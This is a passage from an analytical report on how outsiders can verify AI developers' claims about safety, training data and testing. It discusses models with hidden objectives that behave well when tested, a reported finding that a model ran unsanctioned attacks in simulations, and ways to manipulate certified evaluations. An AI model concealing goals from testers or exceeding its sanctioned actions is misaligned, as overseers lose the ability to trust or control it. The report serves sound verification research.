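### What behavioural tests cannot show

Better documents would not help with every claim. Seth and Sankarapu (2026), in *Behavioural Assurance Cannot Verify the Safety Claims Governance Now Demands*, argue that tests of behaviour alone cannot verify some claims. They accept that such tests can show that a model has a capability, or bound its bias or errors under specified conditions. They object to relying on these tests for claims that something is absent, above all a *hidden objective*, an aim that the model conceals.

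Suppose one model has a hidden objective but behaves well whenever it might be under test, and another has no such objective. Both produce the same test record, so an auditor can't use the record to tell which model they are testing. A clean record would therefore score 0 on the measure of evidence that Bloomfield and Rushby discuss.

That is the extreme case, since a real model might give itself away. If a model with a hidden objective had a 90% chance of doing so during testing, a clean record would score about 0.82. If the chance were 10%, the score would be about 0.05. So a clean record may be strong or nearly worthless evidence, depending on this chance. The auditor doesn't know what it is, and some models can recognise tests.

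Seth and Sankarapu call a safety claim *fragile*, even if it is true, when an independent party can't reproduce the check under comparable conditions or when the evidence is the wrong kind to support the claim.

They then ask whether laws and official guidance rely on fragile claims. For each instrument they compare two things:

- *A*, the access level that the evidence it accepts implicitly assumes
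- *V*, the access level that independent verifiers can currently get

*V* and *A* both use a five-step scale. The first four steps are access to outputs, documents, partial internals and full internals, and the fifth is access by a state body with its own legal powers. The *audit gap* is the distance from *V* to *A*. An instrument is green if *V* is at least as high as *A*. It is amber if richer access under contracts and secure conditions could close the gap, and red if closing it would take access that verifiers don't yet have at scale.

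Their table has 21 rows, including some voluntary and non-binding instruments for comparison. Sixteen rows are amber. The three red rows are a group of articles in the European Union's AI Act that includes its rules on human oversight, California's SB 53 (a 2025 transparency law for developers of the most capable models), and the vetoed bill that preceded SB 53. They count four red rows in the text. The row for a United Nations resolution has no colour. Only Singapore's AI Verify, a testing toolkit with a questionnaire, is partly green, because it mostly covers properties that tests can measure, such as bias and robustness to specified inputs.

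Seth and Sankarapu set *V*, the access verifiers can "currently get", at the highest level that four evaluators (the UK's AI Security Institute, METR, Apollo Research and FAR.AI) could routinely obtain under voluntary agreements in 2024 and 2025. The coding depends on this judgement, and including the one-off arrangements they left out would make the gaps smaller. The baseline is also becoming outdated, because some developers now let outside assessors work inside the company. They acknowledge that the coding is partly normative, and they checked only four of the 21 rows against the original legal text.

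There is also a problem with how Seth and Sankarapu apply the definition. They mark SB 53 red and Article 55 of the AI Act, which covers the most capable general-purpose models, amber, although both have the same access code (behaviour plus documents). SB 53 is red because they think its reports on catastrophic risk imply claims such as the absence of hidden objectives, but the definition refers to the evidence a law accepts, not to what it implies. They also concede that the gap may be partly deliberate, since regulators in other fields often require a documented process when they can't verify the outcome. The colours are therefore best read as an informed opinion about which laws imply claims that nobody can check, and the argument about hidden objectives doesn't depend on them.

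Two experiments give encouraging but limited evidence that access to a model's internals would work better. Seth and Sankarapu cite an experiment with *linear probes*, simple classifiers that researchers train on a model's activations. The probes caught 95–99% of deceptive responses with a false-positive rate of 1%. However, a probe finds only deception that resembles its training examples. In another experiment, a blind game, teams with interpretability tools were much better at uncovering hidden objectives than a team without access to the data, but the game doesn't show how much of the advantage came from the tools and how much from the data.

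Even an auditor with full access to a model's weights could be unable to tell what goals the model has. One reason is that large models represent more concepts than they have separate dimensions for, which researchers call *superposition*, so a single artificial neuron may respond to several unrelated things.

Seth and Sankarapu propose a voluntary pilot to find out what internal evidence can add. A developer would make a claim such as that its model reliably refuses detailed help with making bioweapons, and support it with three things besides the refusal rate:

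- a probe that predicts from the activations whether a request is of this kind
- an experiment that identifies which components the refusals depend on, by replacing their activations
- a comparison showing that the relevant structure appeared during safety training

An outside verifier would try to reproduce the results of all three methods against thresholds fixed in advance, using about one day of computing on one high-end chip, and would publish the outcome even if the attempt failed. According to the paper, the strongest objection is that a probe can give reproducible results without tracking whatever keeps the model safe. The hope is that agreement between the three methods will reduce this risk. If it doesn't, the paper recommends that governments narrow the claims they ask developers to support.

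The pilot seems worth running, but its claims are much easier to check than the hardest ones. It includes only claims that a verifier can decide on a set of test cases, and ordinary tests can already measure whether a model refuses. A good result would show that internal evidence is reproducible, but it would leave open whether the model has hidden objectives.

### Proofs that reveal little

Developers have reason to withhold their weights and data because a rival or a thief could use them. *Show Me You Comply… Without Showing Me Anything* (2025) describes the conflict between laws that require systems to be open to audit and companies' need to protect confidential data and proprietary models. One possible solution is a *zero-knowledge proof*, a cryptographic method for convincing another party that a statement is true without revealing anything else.

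*Certification of Machine Learning Models via Directional Sharpness* (2026) gives the general form. The developer holds a secret *w* and proves that *C*(*w*) = 1, where *C* is a public calculation. For a claim about accuracy, *w* would be the model's weights, and *C* would run the model on the audit questions and output 1 if at least 95% of its answers were right. The developer also publishes a digital fingerprint of the weights, which reveals nothing about them but ties the developer to that version. The auditor learns only that the model with this fingerprint passed.

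*Open Problems in Technical AI Governance* (2024) notes that the same technique can confirm that the weights used to answer customers' requests are the ones an auditor examined. That would settle much of part 4 in the Model M example. The proof assumes that the cryptography is sound and that *C* measures something worth knowing.

These proofs take far more computing than running the model. *AudiFair* (Masserova, Kulkarni and colleagues, 2026) reports taking 42 seconds to produce a fairness proof and 2 seconds to check it, for a dataset of 10,000 records with ten features each. The model consisted of 100 decision trees with at most seven yes-or-no splits each, so those times don't indicate how much computing a proof would take for a language model with billions of weights. Cryptographers have also started developing proofs for language models. *VRMaaS* (2026), which applies verification to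 the reward models used in alignment training, cites zkGPT, a 2025 system for proving that a language model produced a given output.

Secure hardware can provide similar assurance without a mathematical proof of every step. A *trusted execution environment*, or enclave, is a part of a processor that even the machine's operator can't look into. The processor can sign a statement, called an *attestation*, of which software and data it loaded. *Open Problems in Technical AI Governance* describes a scheme in which an auditor, after studying a system, uses the enclaves to produce a certificate that identifies the system, then adds the certificate to a public registry. Customers can then confirm that their answers come from the system the auditor studied. If the certificate covers the output filter as well as the weights, they can also confirm that the same filter is in use.

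An attestation proves which model ran which test, as long as the chip's manufacturer is honest and nobody has broken the enclave's security. Seth and Sankarapu think that enclaves can already host probes and smaller experiments on models with 7 to 70 billion parameters, but they consider the overhead prohibitive at 405 billion and above. In May 2026, cryptographers, hardware specialists and machine-learning researchers met at the *Workshop on Assurance and Verification of AI Development (AViD)*, held in San Francisco by FAR.AI and the Center for AI Safety, to discuss how third parties could verify AI systems.

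In a third kind of proof, a *zero-knowledge proof of training*, the developer publishes a sealed fingerprint of a dataset and then proves that it trained the model correctly on exactly that data. An auditor who has searched the dataset for customers' conversations could then rule out training on a second, secret dataset. But the proof doesn't cover where the data came from or whether the developer tampered with it. *Certification of Machine Learning Models via Directional Sharpness* leaves out attacks in which the provider chooses or forges the dataset, and adds that earlier work on such proofs does the same.

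Proving a whole training run takes much more work than proving one answer, because training repeats the calculation over an enormous number of examples. The most recent system for language models that *VRMaaS* cites is VeriLoRA (2026), which proves a type of fine-tuning that trains a small set of added weights and leaves the rest of the model unchanged.

### When a valid proof misleads

In *Certified in Theory, Broken in Practice* (2026), Luck, Franzese-McLaughlin and colleagues attacked certification schemes of this kind without breaking any of the cryptography. They built a model that a scheme would certify as more than 99% accurate on the audit data but that scored below 30% on fresh data from the same source. For the attack to work, the developer must know at least part of the audit data beforehand. The developer then designs training data so that a model honestly trained on it does well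 on the audit and badly elsewhere, while every proof, including a proof of training, remains valid. *Certified in Theory, Broken in Practice* suggests that a developer might do this if an auditor wants fairness but the developer prefers accuracy.

*Don't Trust the Process* (Paris, Moon and Guo, 2026) makes a broader objection to how researchers build cryptographic and statistical checks. Building one requires turning a complicated governance problem into a computational one. The paper argues that the field does this using shared assumptions it has not examined, and that existing methods contain systematic fallacies as a result. Dishonest developers can exploit these loopholes, leading customers or regulators to trust a process they shouldn't.

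Tamara Paris, one of the three, has since worked on a constructive answer. *Interactive Proofs of Proximity for Model Evaluation* (Couteau, Melissaris and Paris, 2026) summarises the ways to manipulate a provably correct evaluation through the training data, the evaluation data, and the choice of metric and hyperparameters (settings the developer picks).

The metric is the easiest of these to illustrate. Suppose a hiring model recommends 2% of male applicants and 1% of female applicants. The difference is only one percentage point, but men are twice as likely to be recommended. A developer could prove the one-point difference without ever mentioning the ratio. Brundage and colleagues pointed out in 2020 that more general claims tend to be harder to verify. Cryptographic proofs are an extreme case, since they give near-certainty about a very narrow statement.

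The best reply to the problem of evaluation data is to choose the data after the developer can no longer change the model. The procedure that Couteau and colleagues describe goes roughly as follows:

1. The developer and auditors fix the model, a program that generates test inputs, and the rules for marking answers.
2. A later public event that nobody can steer, such as a lottery draw, determines which inputs the program generates.
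3. The developer runs the model on all of them and reports the results.
4. Each auditor re-runs a small random selection, which the developer could not have predicted when it reported.

The fourth step saves auditors much work. Let *g* be the gap between the error auditors will tolerate in a claim and the error they want to catch. The developer's work grows with 1/*g*², but an auditor's grows only with 1/*g*. A set of 8 ln(2*k*/δ)/*g*² inputs is large enough, where *k* is the number of claims to check and δ is the accepted risk that the set is unrepresentative. For ten claims, a gap of five percentage points and a 5% risk, this is about 19,200 inputs. Ten more claims would add only about 2,200. An auditor who re-ran 240 of the inputs would have a 95% chance of catching a developer that had falsified 1.25% of its results, the level of cheating that matters at this gap.

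This reply has limits, most of which Couteau and colleagues set out. It assumes that the developer can't swap the model once the inputs are known, which a sealed fingerprint or an enclave could help ensure. A certificate also lapses as soon as the developer updates the model. And the generated inputs may not resemble what real users type. If the two differ by 2% in total variation distance (the largest difference in the probability they give to any event), an overall failure rate could be off by at most two percentage points. But for a group that makes up 10% of the generated inputs, the bound on the error is 50 points, so a certificate of fairness to a minority could be almost meaningless. Auditors can avoid this problem by collecting real requests, but they then have to gather the whole sample themselves. The number of requests they need grows with 1/*g*², and Couteau and colleagues prove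 that in general no help from the developer can reduce it.

Safety claims are harder to check because people disagree about what is harmful. If the developer's and the auditor's judges give opposite verdicts on 2% of answers, a five-point gap shrinks to one point, and the developer needs about 25 times as many evaluations. At 2.5% the gap disappears and the method fails. That much disagreement seems quite likely for borderline requests, so the method suits a claim such as "the model gives the correct dose" better than "the model's answers are harmless".

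Luck and colleagues also offer a repair. They define security so that a certificate must hold for fresh data as well as for the audit set, and prove that their own protocol template meets this definition. Together the two replies do much to close the loophole in evaluation data, but a developer can still choose a convenient metric, or prove a narrow claim and advertise a broad one. Paris and colleagues want the field to develop non-technical checks alongside the technical ones. That seems right for these remaining loopholes, because someone has to judge whether the developer proved the claim that customers and regulators care about.

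## Claims about training data

A developer that says it trained a model on "responsibly sourced data" is making at least five claims: that the data came from acceptable sources, that the developer had permission to use it, that it removed what it should have removed, that it handled its own users' conversations properly, and that its published description of the data is complete. Outsiders can partly check each claim, but seldom well enough to confirm it.

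To check where training data came from, website owners can look in their server logs for visits by the developer's crawler, the program that collects web pages. A visit shows that the developer fetched a page, but the developer may not have used that page for training. A lack of visits proves little, because developers also use collections of web pages that other organisations gathered.

A claim that a developer had permission to use its training data can mean that it signed a licence, that a website's owner didn't object, or that a legal exception made permission unnecessary. In its data summary for California, Google refers to using protected material "under applicable licenses or pursuant to law", which could cover all three. A model's answers can't show whether anyone consented. Rights holders know whether they signed a licence, so they could refute a claim that everyone gave permission,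 but only if they could also show that the developer used their work.

OpenAI's summary for California mentions steps to "reduce the amount of personal information in our training datasets". A filter that removed 1% of that information would make the statement true. If a company claimed instead to have removed every private phone number, finding one in the training text would refute the claim. A user might get the model to produce such a number, but would then have to show that it hadn't come from a web search or a chance guess.

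When a developer says it doesn't train on users' conversations, users know what they typed but can't see what the company did with it. The scope of the claim also matters, since a developer could truthfully deny training on chats while training on posts from its own social network.

*The Limits of AI Data Transparency Policy* separates the claim that a developer used the data it disclosed from the claim that it disclosed all the data it used. The second is much harder to check from outside, because the checker has to guess which undisclosed source to test for. Cryptographic proofs can show that a model was trained on one fixed dataset, but not where that dataset came from.

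### Testing whether a text was in the training set

Several of these checks depend on showing that a developer trained a model on a particular text. A *membership inference attack* tests for this using the model's behaviour. Language models usually assign higher probabilities to words in text from their training data than to words in other text, so a simple attack averages these probabilities over the text and reports a match if the average is high enough.

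Carlini, Chien and colleagues (2021) argued in *Membership Inference Attacks From First Principles* that attacks should be judged by how many training items they catch while wrongly flagging at most 0.1% of other items, rather than by average accuracy, as was usual. Most earlier attacks did poorly on this measure, and the attack they introduced was ten times as powerful. To see why false positives matter, suppose a publisher has 10,000 articles and a developer trained on 1,000 of them. An attack that catches half of the 1,000 but wrongly flags 5% of the rest would give 500 correct matches and 450 false ones. At a false-positive rate of 0.1%, there would be only nine false matches.

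A membership inference attack with a low overall error rate can still be wrong often in the cases where errors do most damage. In *On the Discredibility of Membership Inference Attacks*, Rezaei and Liu (2022) found that attacks frequently flagged items that closely resembled training items but were not in the training data. They then simulated a dispute in which an auditor uses an attack to persuade a judge that a company trained on sensitive data. The company discredits the auditor by showing how often the attack wrongly flags such similar items. Rezaei and Liu concluded that attacks can identify a group of similar items that a model has memorised, but can't reliably tell which of them the developer used. A newspaper would face this problem if it tried to prove that a developer had trained on its story and a dozen other sites had rewritten that story.

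Zhang, Das and colleagues (2024) make a more basic objection in *Membership Inference Attacks Cannot Prove that a Model Was Trained*. To convince a third party, the owner of a text has to show that the attack would probably not have reported a match if the developer hadn't used the text. Measuring this requires training similar models without the text, which outsiders can't do because they don't know exactly what the training data contained and can't afford to train a large model again. They could try the attack on newer texts that the developer can't have used, but these also differ in subject and vocabulary, so the attack may only be distinguishing older texts from newer ones.

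Showing that a text was absent from the training data is harder still. Suppose everyone accepts that an attack catches 5% of training texts and wrongly flags 0.1% of others. On the measure of evidence that Bloomfield and Rushby discuss, a flag would score 0.96 as evidence that the text was in the training data. The lack of a flag would score only 0.025 as evidence that it was not, because the attack misses 95% of training texts.

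In *Tremblay v. OpenAI*, a US district court allowed data owners to inspect training data for unauthorised use of their work. But an inspector who searches for exact phrases will miss paraphrases, translations and copies with typing errors. *The Limits of AI Data Transparency Policy* describes a 2025 experiment in which Ken Liu and colleagues showed that language models can reproduce a text word for word even when the training data contains none of the short word sequences that such a search looks for. The models assembled the text from fragments. A search that finds no match therefore doesn't rule out that the developer trained on an altered copy.

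Zhang and colleagues accept three kinds of evidence as sound: extracting the text from the model, statistical watermarks in the data, and *canaries*, which are unique pieces of text that someone plants to see whether a model learns them. Liu's experiment weakens the first, at least as proof that the exact text was in the dataset. Canaries avoid the problem of the unknown error rate. Suppose a writer makes up 1,000 random sentences, publishes one chosen at random, and keeps the other 999 secret. If the developer never trained on the published sentence, there is a one in 1,000 chance that it is the sentence the model predicts best, so the writer knows the false-positive rate without training anything.

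Canaries have to be in place before the developer collects the data, so they can't help an author whose novel has been online for years. The developer may also filter them out, by accident or on purpose.

### Three gaps between disclosure and its goals

Lawmakers have tried to reduce the need for such investigation by requiring developers to describe their training data. *The Limits of AI Data Transparency Policy* finds three gaps in this approach.

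The *specification gap* is the difference between a policy's goal and what it makes firms disclose. To find out whether a developer trained on their personal data, people need to be able to submit a document and get a yes or no. The paper calls this membership access and finds that no current policy requires it. Existing laws mostly require descriptions of the data, which can show only that it includes somebody's personal information. Similarly, checking whether a dataset represents the population requires access to the whole dataset or a large random sample of it. A representative dataset doesn't guarantee an unbiased model, nor is it necessary for one, because developers can correct for a skewed dataset during training.

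The *enforcement gap* is the difference between what rules require and what anyone enforces. Nutrition labels on food, which advocates of data disclosure often cite as a model, have a discouraging record in the United States. In 1994 the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) took random samples and found that 48% of products misstated their vitamin A and C content. The FDA and the Department of Agriculture, which share responsibility for labels, both gave up random sampling. Between 1998 and 2008 the FDA won only two court injunctions over misleading labels, in a market with hundreds of thousands of claims. Under federal law, competitors can sue over misleading labels but consumers can't. The juice company POM Wonderful, for example, took Coca-Cola to court over a drink's pomegranate content.

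Rules on disclosing training data look harder to enforce than rules on food labels, because a laboratory can measure the vitamins in juice but cannot recover a full list of sources from a finished model. Developers also have a reason to keep their summaries vague, since a candid one could invite copyright or privacy suits that cost far more than a fine for a poor summary.

The *impact gap* is the gap between disclosing information and changing conduct. Disclosures may overwhelm readers, like the 50 different forms the paper counts in US federal home lending. Customers who understand them may have no alternative if every capable model was trained on most of the public web. Companies can also comply in unhelpful ways. After the US required labels to declare sesame as an allergen, more products listed it because over-reporting was less risky for firms. An AI developer could likewise list thousands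 of sources without indicating which matter. The paper recommends writing disclosures for journalists, academics and nonprofits, who can interpret them for everyone else.

### California's law and the EU's template

An early version of California's AB 2013 would have required a description of each dataset, including sample values, according to a California Assembly analysis. After industry objections about feasibility and trade secrets, legislators required only a "high-level summary". The law has applied since 1 January 2026 to generative AI systems that Californians can use, including those released as far back as 2022. A summary must cover 12 topics, according to *Can California force AI companies to reveal their training data?* in the newsletter Popular AI (2026).

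The EU's AI Act requires every provider of a general-purpose model to publish a "sufficiently detailed summary" of its training content. The European Commission's *Explanatory Notice and Template for the Public Summary of Training Content* (2025) provides the form. Models released since 2 August 2025 need a summary at launch, and older ones by August 2027.

| | AB 2013 | EU template |
|---|---|---|
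| Sources | The sources or owners of the datasets | The name of each public dataset that makes up more than 3% of the public data of its type; a general description of the rest |
| Size | The number of data points, in general ranges | One of three ranges for each type of data |
| Scraped websites | No separate list | The top 10% of domains by amount of content (fewer for small firms) |
| Licences | Whether the developer bought or licensed the datasets | Whether licences exist, and for which types of data |
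| Users' data | Whether the datasets include personal or aggregate consumer information | Whether the developer trained on conversations with its AI, and on data from its other services |
| Cleaning | Whether and why the developer cleaned or processed the data | Measures to honour opt-outs and remove illegal content |
| Enforcement | No named agency; probably the state's Unfair Competition Law, with civil penalties of up to $2,500 per violation | The Commission's AI Office, with fines of up to €15 million or 3% of worldwide turnover, whichever is higher |

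The EU form is generally more detailed, but not on every point. Its middle range for text runs from 1 billion to 10 trillion tokens (words or pieces of words), so two datasets in that range could differ in size by a factor of several thousand. Open Future's *A Step Forward, But Not Far Enough* criticised the Commission for choosing such ranges over precise figures. The list of domains is more useful, because website owners can look for their own. But an unlisted domain may still have been scraped, since a large developer may leave out 90% of the domains it scraped and a small firm 95% or more. The Commission recommends, but does not require, that developers answer questions about the omitted domains.

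Companies have complied better in California so far, though their disclosures contain little detail. OpenAI, Google, Anthropic and xAI, which makes the Grok models, have all posted summaries. OpenAI's covers its systems together and names broad categories such as public material, data from partners and synthetic data. Anthropic's is more detailed than OpenAI's or Google's, but *The Limits of AI Data Transparency Policy* judges none of these three specific enough to protect personal data or copyright.

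xAI has also sued to block the law. It argues that California is compelling it to speak, that the law is too vague, and that even a partial list of sources would help rivals. The state replies that it wants only factual, high-level product information and that xAI hasn't identified a specific trade secret it would have to reveal. A federal judge refused a preliminary injunction on 4 March 2026. The Ninth Circuit, the federal appeals court, heard xAI's appeal on 18 November, and one judge asked the state's lawyer where its power to demand information would end. By 28 November the court had not published a decision, Popular AI reports, and the duty to disclose remained in force. The state's position has an awkward side, because the less a summary reveals, the easier it is to defend in court and the less use it is to anyone checking a claim.

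The EU asked for more detail about training data but at first got very little. Blankvoort, Pandit and Gahntz (2026), in *Quality Assessment of Public Summary of Training Content for GPAI models*, searched for published summaries in January 2026 and found four, plus a similar document for Microsoft's Phi-4 that may not have been meant as a summary. None came from Anthropic, Google, OpenAI, Meta, Mistral or xAI. They scored the five documents on 242 points. The summary for Apertus, a Swiss family of models, scored highest, with 93% for transparency and 97% for usefulness, and the Phi-4 document scored lowest, with 33% and 25%. Microsoft answered a question about whether it had trained on public data by saying that it "follows all relevant laws and regulations pertaining to personal information".

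A company can get a high score by filling in the form well, even if its answers are false or reveal little. Bria AI, which says it trained only on licensed data, scored 100% on every applicable section about data sources, but the form requires very little information about licensed data.

Mätzler's *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information* reports that the AI Office gained its enforcement powers on 2 August 2026 and sent its first formal requests for information on 24 August. Euractiv's *L'UE demande aux développeurs d'IA de détailler leurs pratiques de sécurité* reports that the Commission asked more than 30 companies how they comply with copyright rules. The companies included developers that had not published the form. A company that ignores a request can expect a second one and then a fine.

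These powers should lead to more completed forms, but may not make them more accurate. The European Commission says the AI Office will not check whether a developer trained on any specific work. The Office's new whistleblower tool may do more to expose a false summary, since employees can know about sources that outsiders would not think to test for.

### A data claim that an outsider could refute

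Suppose that a developer announces: "We source our data responsibly and respect the choices of website owners." No website owner could show this to be false. The developer could replace it with the following (the details are invented):

> The training data of version 2.0 contains no text that first appeared on a web page after the site's robots.txt file had barred our crawler, whether we or someone else collected it. While version 2.0 is on sale, anyone can submit a text and see the probability the model assigns to it.

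A robots.txt file lists the pages that crawlers are asked not to visit. The first sentence is a claim about the data, and it rules out the excuse that the text came from somebody else's collection. The second is a commitment to give outsiders the access they need to test that claim.

A website owner could bar the developer's crawler and then publish two canary sentences, each picked at random from a separate set of 1,000. If the model wasn't trained on these sentences, there is a one-in-a-million chance that it assigns both of them the highest probability in their sets. Using two sentences matters because many owners may run the test. If 1,000 owners used one sentence each, about one would get a false match even if the developer had kept its word.

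The owner should repeat the sentences on many pages, because a sentence that appears only once may leave no trace in the model. For the same reason, an owner who finds no trace of the sentences hasn't confirmed the claim. Confirming it would take an auditor who can search the training text, as in part 2 of the Model M example.

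## Claims about testing

A developer that says it "rigorously tested" a model is making at least six component claims:

- *Version*: it tested the same weights and safeguards that it released.
- *Purpose*: the test measured the ability or behaviour that the safety claim is about.
- *Testers*: the people who ran the test had no stake in the result.
- *Elicitation*: the testers tried as hard to draw out the ability as a determined user would.
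- *Threshold*: before seeing any results, the developer fixed the result that would count as dangerous.
- *Completeness*: the report includes every relevant result.

Readers can judge the purpose, and to some extent the elicitation, from a good description of the test. They need matching fingerprints to confirm the version, as in part 4 of the Model M example, and a dated record to confirm the threshold. Completeness is the hardest to check because readers can't see the runs that a report omits. Checking it requires an auditor with the test logs or an employee who speaks up.

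The UK AI Security Institute's *GPT-6 Astra performs unsanctioned supply-chain attacks in simulations* (September 2026) makes a claim with several of these parts. The institute tested Astra before its public release, in simulated cybersecurity exercises with its cyber classifiers off, and found that it carried out unsanctioned attacks more often than GPT-5.6 Sol and GPT-5.5. Readers learn who ran the test, on which model, for what purpose and with which safeguards, but a comparison alone can't show whether Astra passed.

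### Does the test match the claim?

*Validating Claims About AI* (2025), a guide for policymakers from the Stanford University institute HAI, offers three questions to ask about a test: what exactly the developer is claiming, what it tested, and whether the two match. The guide distinguishes a *criterion*, such as accuracy in arithmetic, which a test can measure directly, from a *construct*, such as intelligence, which is too abstract to measure directly. A model that does arithmetic accurately can serve as a calculator, but its accuracy is poor evidence that it is intelligent.

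The guide's main example is GPQA, a respected benchmark of multiple-choice science questions. Suppose a developer cites a high GPQA score as proof of "graduate-level reasoning", a phrase that Stanford HAI takes from Anthropic's publicity. The three answers would be:

1. The developer claims that the model can reason like a graduate student, which is a construct.
2. It tested how many of the multiple-choice questions the model answers correctly, which is a criterion.
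3. The two match only in part. The score supports a claim about questions of this kind. A claim about reasoning also needs evidence that the model worked the answers out instead of recalling them, and that it copes with problems that don't come with a list of options.

A developer wants a high score to be strong evidence of a model's ability when it publicizes the model, but its safety report may depend on a high score being weak evidence. For example, the report may say that a model couldn't help anyone make a weapon even though it does well on virology questions. The three questions apply equally to both kinds of claim.

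A test's format also affects which claims its results can support. Reed, McCaslin and Righetti (2025), in *What do model reports say about their ChemBio benchmark evaluations?*, discuss the Virology Capabilities Test, in which models look for faults in laboratory protocols. OpenAI used a version with one correct answer per question, and its o3 model scored 59%, the same as the older o1. SecureBio, which makes the test, later recommended a harder version in which the model must pick out all the correct answers. On that version o3 scored 44% and o1 scored 35%, which suggests that o3 was better at this work, though a reader who saw only the earlier scores might conclude that it wasn't. The recommendation came too late for OpenAI to follow, but OpenAI could have warned readers that the easier format might hide progress.

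### Results that did not support the conclusions

*AI companies' eval reports mostly don't support their claims* (Stein-Perlman, June 2025) reviewed the dangerous-capability results that OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic had published. Its main complaint was that the companies rarely explained why their results, many of which looked strong, meant that a model was safe.

OpenAI wrote that its models were "on the cusp" of being able to meaningfully help novices create known biological threats. In the four biology tests it reported for o3, the model scored near the maximum on one and matched or beat human experts on the other three. OpenAI didn't explain why these scores fell short of its threshold, or which scores would have reached it. It also said that its models could not "sufficiently succeed" at professional-level hacking challenges, although its Deep Research system had solved 70%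 of them.

DeepMind said Gemini 2.5 Pro lacked dangerous chemical and biological capabilities, and published results on six multiple-choice tests without human scores for comparison. When Reed and colleagues added expert scores from other publications, the model outscored the experts on three tests and perhaps matched them on the other three, although the experts had taken a harder version of one of them. Anthropic said Claude Sonnet 4 was below its thresholds of concern and repeatedly noted that it was less capable than Claude Opus 4. That comparison can't show that Sonnet 4 is safe, since both models could be dangerous.

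Stein-Perlman also thought that weak elicitation made the models look less capable than they were, and gave three examples:

- Meta concluded from its tests that its models had no dangerous cyber capabilities. Other researchers repeated the tests with better elicitation, and on one set the score rose from 5% to 100%.
- On part of a benchmark of AI research tasks, Anthropic got a score of 0.21 from Claude Sonnet 3.6. METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, had already got 0.51 from the same model. Anthropic said that the two scores were not directly comparable.
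- DeepMind first reported about 0.15 on its only test of AI research ability, counting one attempt per task. When it recalculated the score to allow several attempts, the result was about 0.72.

Allowing several attempts makes a large difference because users can often try again and keep the best result. A model that succeeds on 10% of single attempts would succeed at least once in ten independent attempts about 65% of the time.

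An unsupported conclusion may still be true. Stein-Perlman accepts that Meta's model did not have dangerous cyber capabilities, even though Meta's tests couldn't have shown this. One reader defended the companies' high thresholds by arguing that benchmarks don't require long-term memory or learning on the job, so a model may do better on them than in real work. This argument is reasonable, but a developer that relies on it should make it in the report, where others can examine it.

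### What two surveys found missing

Stein-Perlman chose the examples of poor elicitation by hand. Two surveys from the same year covered reporting more systematically. The first, *Audit Cards* (Staufer, Reuel and colleagues, 2025), scored 20 evaluation reports that developers and outside organisations published between 2023 and 2025. Each report was scored on nine items, with 0 for no information, 1 for minimal information and 2 for a comprehensive account. The average score was 0.86.

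| What a report should explain | Average score, out of 2 |
|---|---|
| The limits of the evaluation | 1.30 |
| What the testers evaluated, and why | 1.25 |
| How they did it | 1.15 |
| Reasons for the choice of methods | 1.10 |
| Independent review, and how to send corrections | 1.10 |
| Who the testers were | 0.75 |
| Assumptions behind the test | 0.56 |
| What access, time and money the testers had | 0.35 |
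| How the testers got the job, and who paid them | 0.15 |

Thirteen of the 20 reports had nothing on access and resources, so readers couldn't tell whether a low test score was due to the model or to rushed testing. Seventeen had nothing on how the testers were chosen or who paid them, which readers need to know to judge the testers' independence. Disclosure varied even within one company, with average disclosure scores ranging from 0.56 to 1.44 across four Google DeepMind documents. These scores don't measure the quality of the tests, so a report could earn full marks for review by stating that nobody had reviewed it and explaining why.

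In the second survey, Reed and colleagues compared three reports from spring 2025, on OpenAI's o3, Anthropic's Claude 4 and DeepMind's Gemini 2.5 Pro, with *STREAM (ChemBio)*, a reporting standard for chemical and biological benchmarks. The standard drew on consultation with 23 experts from government, civil society, universities and AI companies. Eight of the standard's 23 criteria were fully met by at least one report, another eight were partly met by at least one, and the remaining seven were met by none.

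Those totals use the best result from any of the three reports on each criterion, and the account of any single test was usually much less complete. OpenAI at least partly met 11 of 20 applicable criteria for one benchmark and 8 of 22 for another. Anthropic's best was 11 of 23, and DeepMind's was 5 of 19. The criteria that no report met included giving a sample question, describing the elicitation in full, and naming a result that would have proved the conclusion wrong. So even a reader with all three reports could not have confirmed the elicitation and threshold parts of "rigorously tested".

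Two analysts scored most of the benchmarks separately and resolved disagreements with a third analyst, and the companies had a chance to object. The three reports were among the most detailed available, so the industry as a whole was probably doing worse. However, all three were published before the standard, and the survey left out expert red teaming and experiments with human participants.

### What has changed since

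Stein-Perlman asked companies to explain how they interpret their results and what would change their minds. By late 2026 Anthropic was explaining much more about how it interpreted its results. Its September card for Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1 uses two thresholds for chemical and biological weapons. A model has reached CB-1 if it could meaningfully help someone with a basic technical background make a known weapon, and CB-2 if it could stand in for the rare experts needed to develop a new one. Anthropic judged, "with some uncertainty", that Mythos 5.1 had reached CB-1 but not CB-2. It therefore no longer had to argue that the model was harmless, and could rely on safeguards for CB-1. METR also tested the model's ability to do AI research, and its findings were consistent with Anthropic's.

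Anthropic's *Risk Report* (August 2026) divides its case on misalignment into eight numbered claims, some with sub-claims. Claim 7, that "threat modeling is sufficient", is part of a residual claim. The report also announces updated thresholds for automated AI research and for new chemical and biological weapons. Because thresholds can change, a statement that a model is "below the threshold" needs a date.

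Anthropic still doesn't make clear what test result would lead it to conclude that a model has reached CB-2. For Mythos 5.2, released in November, it had teams of experts work on biological problems with the model's help. Graders estimated that the teams' reports would have taken 15 working days to reproduce without the model, compared with 8.4 days for Claude Opus 5.5. No report has yet scored above 3 out of 10 for feasibility. In *Fable and Mythos 5.2*, Mowshowitz (2026) agreed with the company that the model had not reached CB-2, but wanted to know how many more days would have met the threshold.

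### What a clean result proves

Suppose that a developer has dealt with all of these problems and reports that its model never failed in 1,000 trials. If the model fails each trial independently with probability *p*, the chance of seeing no failures in *n* trials is (1 − *p*)ⁿ. The highest failure rate still compatible with a clean result, at 95% confidence, is the *p* that brings this chance down to 5%:

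(1 − *p*)ⁿ = 0.05, so *p* = 1 − 0.05^(1/*n*), or roughly 3/*n*

For 1,000 trials this gives about 0.3%. A failure rate of 0.3% would mean about 30,000 failures in ten million similar uses. The true number may be far lower, or even zero, but the test can't distinguish between these possibilities. The developer would need about three million trials without a failure to lower the limit to ten failures in ten million uses.

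The limit also depends on how the developer counts failures. With one failure in 1,000 trials, it would be about 0.47%, or 47,000 failures in ten million uses. A developer that discarded that one failed run as a glitch would understate the limit by more than a third. If an automatic grader misses half of all failures, the limit for a test with no recorded failures doubles to 0.6%.

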